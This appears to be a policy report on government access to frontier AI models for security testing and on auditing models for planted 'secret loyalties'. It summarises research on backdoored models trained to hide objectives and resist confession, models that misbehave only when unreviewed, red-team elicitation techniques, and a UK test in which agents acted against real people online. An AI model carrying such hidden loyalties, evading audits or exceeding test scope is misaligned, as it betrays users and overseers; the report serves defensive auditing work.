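CAISI announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older two to fit its new instructions. All five agreements cover testing before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", which is level two on the scale. That wording does not specify which developers do this or for which models. The announcement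 does not mention reasoning traces, fine-tuning, weights or training data.

NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but did not say how much access the testers had in any of them. According to NIST, the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further than NIST by stating that the tests will take place in such environments.

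Within a week the Commerce Department had removed from its website the announcement of the three new agreements, which was one of the few official descriptions of what the developers had agreed to. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to her request for comment, and Transformer later described the removal as unexplained. The text is still available because NIST also sent the announcement out as an e-mail bulletin. CAISI continued testing, so the removal apparently did not end the agreements.

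More is public about UK AISI's access, though much of it comes from the developers. OpenAI's September 2025 account, which survives in a repost titled *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), covers tests of the safeguards against ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 helping to make biological weapons. The institute began these tests in May 2025. OpenAI gave it specially built configurations and testing resources that the public does not have, and the two teams met roughly every week. The extra access helped the testers find failures that would have been harder for an outside attacker to reproduce.

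In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network with models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI reports that the institute disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's underlying capability, and gave the agents live internet access so they would work more like human attackers. Neither model was on sale in the configuration the institute tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. UK AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

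"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or the models it already used. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing. The first is level one. The other two could be almost anywhere on the scale, depending on what the developer let the agency do with its copy.

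Developers may physically hand over their models under the White House's pre-release access scheme, set up under Executive Order 14409. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of who did.

People could easily assume that any of these arrangements goes deeper than the public record supports:

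| Arrangement | Deepest access on public record | Assumption without public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with five developers | Level two | That testing in a classified facility lets testers open the weights |
| UK AISI's tests | Level two, with some unspecified private resources | That those resources include reasoning traces or weights |
| The NSA's talks with developers | Use of some models | That developers already give it unreleased models |
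| The White House scheme | A copy in secure storage, its level unspecified | That testers may inspect the copy that the government stores |

A developer can encrypt a model it puts on a government computer, or allow testers only to query it, so storing the model there is weak evidence of level five access. No public source shows that a government tester has had training data, logs or interviews for a loyalty audit, though testers could have had them in secret.

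### The tested model and the purchased model

Capability testers ask for reduced safeguards because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They want to know how much damage it could cause if someone got past its protections, so they can test a version that no customer will use. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties needs findings that apply to the version the agency will use.

The intelligence tool that leaves one suspect out of its summaries might do so because a classifier blocks any text linking that suspect to bribery. Testers who received the model with its classifiers off would miss this fault. The fault might instead be in the weights, where an insider added it during the last stage of training. If the testers' low-refusal version came from an earlier stage, it would not contain the fault. If the developer made that version by retraining the finished model, the retraining might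 have weakened the loyalty or changed what triggers it.

Finding no hidden loyalty in an altered version of a model proves little about the product, though finding one would be a very good reason to search the product. An auditor needs access to both versions and a written account of how they differ.

Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which reduces the chance that testers examine an outdated version. But developers keep changing models after release, which leaves another gap in testing. In the Astra system card, OpenAI cautions that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. One product name can cover several sets of weights, and an insider could tamper with any of them after testing ends.

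The versions that matter most to governments may never reach CAISI or UK AISI. GPT-5.6 became available to federal customers in August 2026 through a service approved under FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud software. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA has a special arrangement with Anthropic and is trying out "versions" of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. There is no public evidence that either institute tested the copies these customers run. CAISI's agreements refer to models "before they are publicly available", and a model built only for intelligence agencies never becomes publicly available. The agreements also allow for "other research", so CAISI could ask to see such a model, but the developer could reasonably reply that the agreement does not cover it. UK AISI would have an even weaker claim to a version made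 for US intelligence agencies.

A checksum could help confirm that an agency is using the same model the testers examined. The testers would record the checksum of the weights they examined, and the agency would compare it with the checksum of the file it installed. This method fails if the developer compresses the model after testing to run it more cheaply, because compression also changes the checksum. An agency that uses the model over the internet has no file to check, so it has to trust the developer about which version it is using.

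### Why developers hold back weights and training data

The weights are a complete working copy of the product. Anyone who stole them could run the model indefinitely and train away its refusals. OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies of Astra's weights and has tightened access to them within the company. Each additional site that held a copy would give spies another target.

Developers also limit access to protect trade secrets. Rivals would learn a lot from how a developer chooses and filters its training data. Even reasoning traces have commercial value, because a competitor can train a smaller model on a large model's output, a process called distillation. American officials have grown more vocal about Chinese companies taking intellectual property this way, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

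Training records and logs may also contain material from customers. OpenAI, for example, bases some of its safety tests on difficult conversations from real use. Officials allowed to search such records could see the private business of another government, or of a law firm that is suing their own.

Developers may also distrust a government that asks for access. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on certain military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. A developer in that position might fear that an agency would keep its test copy or use it for something other than testing. Executive Order 14409 allows for terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, but it does not specify the protections, including those for weights, according to lawyers writing for Mondaq. Terms that limited use to cyber tests would protect the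 developer from misuse of its model, but could also stop testers from checking the copy for hidden loyalties.

Developers could also cite UK AISI's exercise in July as a reason to supervise how testers configure their models. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs they acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It said a possible cause was that it had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. The incident is poor evidence that the institute would lose a file of model weights, because protecting weights requires different precautions.

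The simplest way to address fears of theft is for testers to work at the developer's offices, on its computers, so the weights stay where they are. Under supervised access, testers design experiments for the developer's engineers to run, or they use an interface that shows the activations for a given input but prevents anyone from copying the model. For training data, testers could submit search terms and receive only the matching passages.

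These arrangements suit a capability test better than an audit in which the developer is a suspect. An executive who controlled the computers could present a clean copy of the model or leave passages out of the search results. Engineers who ran the experiments would learn which principals the testers had in mind. Testers who held secret intelligence about a foreign principal might not be able to use it in a commercial office. If the developer recorded checksums of its datasets as it trained on them, testers could at least detect a later substitution, but not data that the developer had never recorded.

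The alternative is to move the model to premises the developer does not control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models for the cyber scheme. These centres already work for the Pentagon in secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, so a company might hand weights to one of them more readily than to an intelligence agency. However, the proposal covers hacking ability, and a loyalty audit would need wider terms. Software may eventually reduce how much each side has to reveal. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions that CAISI began working in March 2026 with OpenMined, which develops privacy software, on evaluating models while keeping data confidential.

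### What "voluntary" means in practice

The public descriptions of CAISI's agreements mention no minimum term, notice period or penalty for leaving. A developer could apparently withdraw, hold back a particular model or offer less access than before. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the big developers can likewise limit private evaluation firms' access and do without their evaluations.

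Mondaq expects the White House scheme to be closer to mandatory in practice, since a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Anthropic's behaviour offers some support for this. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the company renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while fighting other parts of the government in court.

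This pressure works best at getting developers to take part at all. It does much less to get testers from level two to level five, because outsiders cannot see which level a developer granted. Fortune (2026) reported that only the companies that may join the White House scheme know its details, so a civilian agency could learn that the government had reviewed a model without knowing whether anyone had examined the weights.

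The government can also cut off its own testers' access. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during Anthropic's dispute with the administration over export controls, although the agency had no objection to the model.

Testers may also have little time. The 30-day limit in the White House scheme replaced a 90-day review that officials had considered, according to Mondaq. A team with prepared hacking tasks can do a lot in a month, but an auditor who has to list possible principals and read training records might spend most of it deciding where to look. Asking for the model earlier would give the auditor more time, but with an unfinished version.

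### Models outside the White House scheme

The scheme covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only if they are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. Axios reports that the scheme does not clearly define either condition, and that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. Limiting the scheme to advanced models makes some sense for cyber capabilities, which are greatest in the largest models, but a much smaller model can have a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger planted one in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and an agency might well choose a cheap model to sort its documents.

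The scheme also excludes open-weight models. The White House has not explained why, but Tech Brew suggests that a safety review would achieve little when anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. That reasoning does not apply to hidden loyalties. People who download a model would not know about a hidden loyalty, so they would have no reason to train it out, and it would remain in every system they built on the model.

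Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for these models, because it depends on developers that want to cooperate with Washington. He sees restricting their use as a separate fight over access and procurement. The administration has considered other measures, including an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies they might still extend the scheme to open-weight models.

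Auditors can examine open-weight models without the scheme, because anyone can download the weights, fine-tune them and inspect the activations for as long as they like. CAISI can therefore reach level five with Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot. It would have no training records and no staff to interview, and it would have to find out which altered copy a contractor had installed. Even so, as far as the public record shows, American testers can inspect a Chinese open-weight model more deeply than the closed American models their government buys.

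## People, clearances and secure computers

An agency that obtains a model's weights still needs people who can examine them. If the model runs on a classified network, those people also need security clearances, a room approved for secret work and computers powerful enough to run the model there.

CAISI has advertised for cleared specialists and for people who could look for tampering, but for separate jobs. It required applicants for a job assessing models' hacking skills to hold a current TS/SCI clearance. Top Secret (TS) is the highest of the three American levels, and sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material that only people approved for it may see. A second advertisement, CAISI's *Biologist lead large language model chemical biological security evaluations*, set the same condition. CAISI listed no clearance requirement for researchers on its Agent Security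 team, whose duties include assessing data poisoning. That team's work is the closest CAISI has to a loyalty audit, and some of its members may hold clearances anyway.

### What an audit on a classified network requires

Auditors don't always need clearances. A developer's original commercial model is a trade secret rather than a state secret, so uncleared researchers can study it if the developer agrees. Auditors do need clearances once an agency fine-tunes the model on secret documents. The new weights may reproduce passages from those documents, so the agency has to protect them just as carefully. The test questions may also be secret. For example, auditors checking whether an intelligence tool omits a particular suspect need realistic intercepts about that suspect.

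For such an audit, each tester needs a clearance at the level of the network and permission to see the programme's material. The team needs enough computing power inside an accredited room, and staff normally leave their phones outside. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, so the team needs 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it, and more to record its activations or train copies. Because the network is cut off from the internet, the team also has to get its analysis software approved and carry it in. A security officer has to review any results before they leave.

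In a 2026 analysis of CAISI's budget, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, listed critical questions that go unanswered because nobody has the resources to investigate them. One was whether AI systems already running on the government's classified infrastructure have exploitable vulnerabilities.

In NSPM-11, the White House tried to address the shortage of machines. The memorandum gave officials until 3 September 2026 to produce a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and an "AI test range" for national security uses. A test range could work well for a loyalty audit because testers could feed a model invented intercepts and watch what it did with them. But the memorandum made the range conditional on funding from Congress and reserved no time on the new machines for auditors.

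UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The institute describes this as part of Britain's programme of research computers and does not mention any authority to run secret models on them.

Agencies can reduce the number of cleared researchers they need by dividing the work. Uncleared researchers develop a method on open-weight models, and cleared colleagues apply it to the secret fine-tuned model. This works when the results are clear, but the researchers who developed the method are best able to interpret an odd result, and they are not allowed to see it.

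Nationality and residence rules also affect who can do this work. CAISI employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. UK AISI can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says that vetting depends on residence. Security Check (SC) clearance, which covers regular work with Secret material, usually requires at least two years in the country. Developed Vetting (DV), which covers regular work with Top Secret material, usually requires ten. A Canadian researcher who had just moved to London could join UK AISI immediately but might wait ten years to examine a model on a Top Secret network.

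### The skills an audit takes

Few researchers have all the skills in this table, so an audit needs a team.

| Skill | Use in a loyalty audit | Government bodies with public signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, the study of what a model's activations represent | Finding a principal inside a model that is behaving normally | UK AISI |
| Training test models | Planting known loyalties to check whether a method finds them | UK AISI, for other kinds of misbehaviour |
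| Red-teaming | Provoking the hidden behaviour | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Statistics | Distinguishing a rare pattern from chance | CAISI |
| Intelligence tradecraft | Listing likely principals and how each could have reached the model | The NSA, CAISI's cyber team, Britain's GCHQ |

Much of this evidence comes from job descriptions, which show what a body intends to do, not how well it does it. The best published example of the work itself is a red-teaming exercise, the agent test in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. UK AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. CAISI's Applied Systems team checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, the kind of statistical work NIST has long done in other fields.

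UK AISI has the clearest claim to interpretability expertise. A reposted job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes a Model Transparency team that uses white-box methods to find misalignment that behavioural tests alone would miss. One such method is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a particular property in a model's activations. The team also makes open-weight models misbehave in known ways to study the result. Auditors would use much the same technique to plant a loyalty in a model so they could practise finding it. According to the advertisement, the institute also has access to reasoning traces from several developers. This is level three on the scale of access, one level deeper than the developers' own accounts indicate.

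The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised a post that required eligibility for SC clearance and listed interpretability as one of the qualifying skills.

Intelligence services have more experience working out who might have corrupted a model. They know which companies a foreign state has tried to penetrate and how it recruits employees, which a machine-learning researcher would struggle to work out from the model's weights. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the United States, the NSA has the same kind of knowledge, as well as cleared staff and classified networks, but there is little public evidence of how many of its staff can do interpretability research.

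### What TRAINS adds

CAISI can borrow some of what it lacks through the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024:

- the Defense Department, including CDAO and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
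- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, but NIST did not name the newcomers.

Together, these members could supply most of an audit team. CAISI has agreements with the developers and employs machine-learning researchers. The Energy Department has national security resources and, according to Transformer, a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A joint team could develop a method at CAISI, run it on a classified machine at a national laboratory, and ask NSA analysts which principals to look for.

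Nobody has said publicly that TRAINS has done anything like this. Its stated fields are nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, so hidden loyalties are at best implied. When NIST announced that members would build benchmarks, assess risks and run red-team exercises together, it named no completed test or report. Any results may be classified. Member agencies also lend their experts and equipment, and can presumably take them back for urgent work of their own.

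The TRAINS taskforce may also have become easier to neglect. NIST described it as carrying out a Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 later rescinded. The rescission did not abolish TRAINS, but CAISI can no longer cite the memorandum when it asks other agencies for help.

Britain has a smaller partnership that could serve a similar purpose. Brian Sims reported in *Security Matters* that the Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8.22 million of public money. It brings together GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence ministry's science laboratory, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. It aims to improve Britain's resistance to cyberattacks, so auditing AI models for hidden loyalties would extend its work.

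### Reconciling the budgets

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $28 million, mostly because they count different things. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says Congress set aside the same amount for fiscal 2026. Transformer puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Its CAISI figure adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. NIST spread the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so $10 million may have been the better figure by the time Associated Press published in November.

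UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $88 million at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million, so both published ratios are roughly right.

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST gives CAISI a base of $11 million and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. NIST does not explain why its base is $1 million higher than the figure in the House letter. Gates and Szakal (2026) give the requested total as $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*. They appear to have measured the increase from the 2026 budget before NIST adjusted it for inflation, which makes the increase $17 million.

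CAISI cannot spend any of the increase until Congress provides it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million, the most the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling allowed. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). IFP estimates that a limited CAISI, which could run basic checks of foreign models for backdoors, would need $26 million a year, and that one able to carry out all its tasks would need $84 million. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the government budget that Britain spends on UK AISI.

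### Headcounts, vacancies and departures

In its report for the year to March 2026, DSIT, the British science ministry, says UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. The UK government has since announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* that responsibility for the institute will move to a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet.

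Outsiders have to estimate CAISI's size. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If the same ratio holds for technical staff, CAISI would have about 30. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing. An estimate of 30 to 40 technical staff therefore seems reasonable. NIST's whole AI programme, which includes CAISI, has 93 positions.

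The budget request would add 34 positions, which NIST counts as 25 full-time staff in the first year because some would be vacant for part of it. The new jobs include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. No job title includes interpretability or counterintelligence, though the research scientists could do interpretability work.

CAISI's careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, lists each of its six teams as "not hiring at this time". Associated Press reports that people have left the centre, without giving a number, and that it has no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's own head is now filling in. NIST as a whole had already lost about 420 employees by May 2025, according to its *Budget updates and discussion*.

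UK AISI has also had turnover. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, although another page on its site still lists Irving as chief scientist. The careers page shows no technical vacancies, but such listings change often.

### Pay and hiring

In December 2025 NIST advertised a CAISI evaluation job paying $120,579 to $195,200 a year. The top of that range is also the maximum for GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. IFP argues that CAISI must pay more than this to attract senior researchers and team leaders who could work in industry, and points out that NIST can do so through special scientific posts or appointments outside the normal civil service rules.

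UK AISI supplements civil service pay with a "technical talent allowance". One of its advertisements, reposted on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, offers packages of £125,000 to £145,000, of which only £68,770 is basic salary. The job requires SC clearance and a willingness to undergo DV. At the exchange rate used earlier, £145,000 is about $193,000, so UK AISI and CAISI pay their well-qualified researchers similar amounts.

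CAISI can hire quickly. It has used direct-hire authority, which lets it recruit without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans. These appointments can be extended to at most four years, and new employees may have to serve a one-year trial period. At the end of that year they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". A researcher who had just accused a powerful official's favoured supplier might worry about not being certified.

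NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special pay and hiring powers for AI specialists. It also gave the federal personnel office until 3 October 2026 to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of specialists from outside government who would help when needed. A reserve could supply rare skills for a few weeks at a time, which suits an audit. But the public text does not say who would clear the reservists in advance, and specialists will probably arrive too late if they apply for clearance only after an agency becomes suspicious of a model.

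CAISI can also borrow staff from other agencies without charge, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows temporary assignments from universities and certain other bodies. IFP considers such loans a stopgap that would not be enough even for a limited CAISI.

### Testers who come from the developers

Many people who understand how a frontier model is trained learned it at the companies the government wants to check. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. Former employees like these know where a developer keeps its training records and which employees could alter them, while an auditor who has never worked at a developer might not know what to ask for.

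The same experience creates a conflict of interest when the developer is a suspect. A tester may own shares in the company, have friends on the team being examined or hope to return there. CAISI's four-year limit makes the last problem worse, because its testers know they will need another job soon. The centre requires new staff to disclose their finances within 30 days and every year after that. These disclosures would reveal shares in a former employer, but not a hope of working there again.

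An agency could bar testers from auditing a company they had worked for, and make them wait before taking a job at one they had audited. The waiting period would put off some applicants. The bar would be hard to apply in a team of about 30, which might have only two or three people able to interpret a model's activations. If two of them came from the same developer, the agency would have to either let them audit that developer's models despite the conflict of interest or do the audit with less expertise.

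Money from industry could create a similar conflict. IFP supports a bill, the EPIC Act, that would set up a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and other work at NIST. The foundation would help CAISI find researchers, but auditors should not examine models from a developer that paid for their fellowship.

### How much work the audits would take

As an illustration, suppose that developers release 20 models a year that matter to the government, and that four people need six weeks to audit each one. Suppose also that agencies and contractors make ten fine-tunes of each model, that each fine-tune takes another six person-weeks to audit, and that one employee works 45 weeks a year.

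| Work | Calculation | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 20 × 4 × 6 | 480 | About 11 |
| Fine-tunes | 20 × 10 × 6 | 1,200 | About 27 |
| Both | 480 + 1,200 | 1,680 | About 37 |

Auditing the original models alone would take roughly a third of CAISI's estimated staff. Auditing the fine-tunes as well would take about as many people as the entire centre employs, and the centre would still have all its present work to do. At IFP's $350,000 per person, the 37 auditors would cost $13 million a year, more than Congress gave CAISI for all its work in 2026. UK AISI could supply 37 auditors only by moving about a third of its technical staff from research on subjects such as cyber misuse and loss of control.

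Many of the 27 people working on fine-tunes would also need clearances, because the fine-tunes are the versions most likely to contain secret data. The example also assumes that the auditors have a reliable method. IFP describes building evaluations for backdoors as an open research problem that could occupy many more staff, although it expects researchers outside government to do much of the work.

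The total depends heavily on how many fine-tunes the government chooses to check. If auditors examined only the fifth used for the most sensitive intelligence and military work, they would check 40 a year instead of 200. That would take 240 person-weeks, or about five full-time staff, bringing the whole programme to about 16. CAISI could manage that with half of the 34 positions in its budget request, if Congress funded them and enough of the new staff could get clearances.

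## Searching for a loyalty by questioning the model

An agency with no AI researchers and only public access to a model can still audit it by giving it pairs of tasks that differ only in who benefits and checking whether the answers favour anyone. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a comprehensive evaluation would need to cover a prioritised set of principals (those the model might be loyal to), in scenarios where their interests are at stake, with matched controls.

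### How a paired test works

The auditors begin with the list of possible principals, since the audit can detect loyalty only to actors on it. For each candidate, they write scenarios in which a loyal model could act to the candidate's benefit. To test the intelligence tool that protects a favoured suspect, they could prepare a file of intercepts suggesting that a company paid a bribe, and ask for a summary. One version of the file names the candidate and the other names a comparable company. Because a model's answers vary, the auditors run each version many times and count how often the summary omits the named company.

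A gap between the two counts could have an innocent cause, such as training data that covers one company more than the other. The auditors therefore run the same pairs through a baseline model that they believe has no hidden loyalty. If the audited model omits the candidate at a rate *a*₁ and the other company at a rate *a*₂, and the baseline's rates are *b*₁ and *b*₂, the indication of loyalty is (*a*₁ − *a*₂) − (*b*₁ − *b*₂). Suppose the audited model omits the candidate from 12% of summaries and the other company from 4%, while the baseline's rates are 5% and 4%. The result is 8 − 1, or 7 percentage points of unexplained favouritism.

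Good baselines are hard to find. An agency checking a contractor's fine-tune can compare it with the developer's original model, but the comparison would miss any loyalty already in the original, because both models would have it. For a closed model, the agency may have to use an older version or a competitor's product, which will also differ in ways unrelated to any loyalty.

Auditors should also use several comparison companies, because a single one could resemble the principal too closely. One of the models that Lamerton and Roger built was less selective in its loyalty than the others. It showed loyal behaviour in 77% of conversations about its principal, but also in 9 of 17 about a politician who resembled him, and in none of 11 about a more distant figure. Auditors who used only the lookalike as a control would have seen a much smaller gap.

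Auditors need many runs to find small gaps. If the normal omission rate is 5% and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, and about 8,100 to detect a rise to 6%. Testing many candidates also makes a false alarm more likely. If the auditors test 50 candidates and accept a 5% risk on each, a clean model has a 92% chance of failing at least one test. Accepting only a 0.1% risk on each candidate brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but more than doubles the number of runs needed.

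### The "Narrow Secret Loyalty" trials

Lamerton and Roger tested how well black-box auditors with different amounts of prior knowledge could find their main models' loyalty to one politician. These models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights.

They tried five techniques with fixed prompts. In the simplest, they asked the model whom it served. In two others, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer, or of a supposedly private note, and let the model continue. They also removed the chat format so that the model just continued a piece of text, and they had it write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. They ran ten prompts three times for each technique, which gave 150 replies per model at each level of knowledge. Separately, they ran Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and holds whole conversations with the audited model, 20 times per model at each level.

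| Level | What the auditors knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty, out of 150 per model | Result with Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | Loyal behaviour did not appear |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | Loyal behaviour did not appear |
| 3 | The conditions that activate this loyalty, but not its principal | 0 | Loyal behaviour did not appear |
| 4 | The principal, but not the conditions | 5 to 9 | Scores close to those of clean models |
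| 5 | Both | 7 to 25 | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

Lamerton and Roger describe detection at level four as low, and only 3% to 6% of replies revealed the loyalty. But an agency needs to know whether the whole audit would catch the model. Each of the three models produced at least five revealing replies out of 150, so an auditor who knew the principal and read every reply would have had evidence against all of them. Three other 7-billion-weight models, trained on data with a much smaller share of loyal examples, were harder to catch. At level four, two of them produced one revealing reply each, and the third produced none.

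The auditor would also have had to tell real confessions from invented ones, because models often make up hidden objectives when pressed with leading questions. Lamerton and Roger used another AI model to grade the replies, and it flagged 106 across all the models and levels. They confirmed only 71 by hand, so about a third of the flags were false alarms. The grader's instructions described the loyalty exactly, so it could reject any confession that gave the wrong principal or the wrong conditions. A real auditor would not have known the loyalty and could not have made that check.

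After this checking, the five fixed techniques produced no false alarms on the clean versions of the models. But when Petri played angry supporters of the politician at level five and pressed the models for help, the clean 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the loyal model of the same size. That difference may be chance, since each model had only 20 audits, but the 70% rate shows how easily a tester can make a small clean model look loyal by pushing it hard enough.

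Changing the principal's name gave a clearer signal. At level five, the 7-billion-weight model appeared loyal in 18% of replies when the fixed techniques named the real principal, and in 4% to 8% when they named one of four others. The same comparison using Petri at level four showed no meaningful difference. Paired tests can confirm a suspicion about a particular principal, but in these trials they worked only when the auditors also knew what activated the loyalty.

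Automatic graders can also fail to grade the most relevant conversations. When Lamerton and Roger measured how often the loyalty activated, 271 of 34,447 turns set off the grader's own content filters and went ungraded, even after several attempts. Of those turns, 83% came from the conversations designed to bring out the loyalty, so an auditor who counted ungraded turns as passes would lose some of the best evidence.

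The trials used small models, and a true rate of about 2% could still go undetected in 150 replies. In a summary for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Lamerton and Roger concluded that auditors would probably also need to monitor training data and look inside the model.

### Larger models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a similar contest on models with 70 billion weights. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

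The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. This rose to 58.0% with a tool that wrote many fragments of text for the model to continue. Giving the agent summaries of Petri's conversations lowered the rate to 30.9%, partly because it used its questions to follow up on what Petri had flagged as suspicious. The average across all tools was 22.2% on the models that were hardest to audit.

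These figures probably overstate an auditor's chances of finding a loyalty, because they are averages over all 14 behaviours, and some of the other behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Every model also had a behaviour to find, so the results do not show how often the agent would have accused a model that had none.

One result suggests that an auditor may be able to find a loyalty without knowing the principal. Some of the models gave only favourable feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the models write the user's messages, they wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Both models had received the weaker of two kinds of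 training against confession.

Questioning has failed in other work. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied models with 8 billion weights that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answer. They tried ten ways of getting the models to talk about their behaviour, with 100 replies for each, but could not tell the five bad models from five clean ones. Training copies of the models further worked better, but it requires deeper access.

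Kane and colleagues also checked 13 smaller AuditBench models using prompts designed to bring out each one's known behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half its replies and at least 20 percentage points more often than the unmodified model. Only seven passed, and the model that favours Russia was not among them. The researchers set this threshold to select clear examples for further experiments, but an agency that demanded such strong evidence would miss many faults even if it already knew which questions to ask.

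A model may also be unable to describe its own aim. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 70-billion-weight model with a planted objective and its unmodified original were each asked 22 yes-or-no questions. It concludes that self-reports are often too error-prone for real audits, and that the altered model may not know its objective. Anthropic has also described a model with a planted objective that withstands black-box red-teaming. Auditors should therefore rely more on a model's behavior in scenarios than on its self-reports.

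### How many questions a rare behaviour takes

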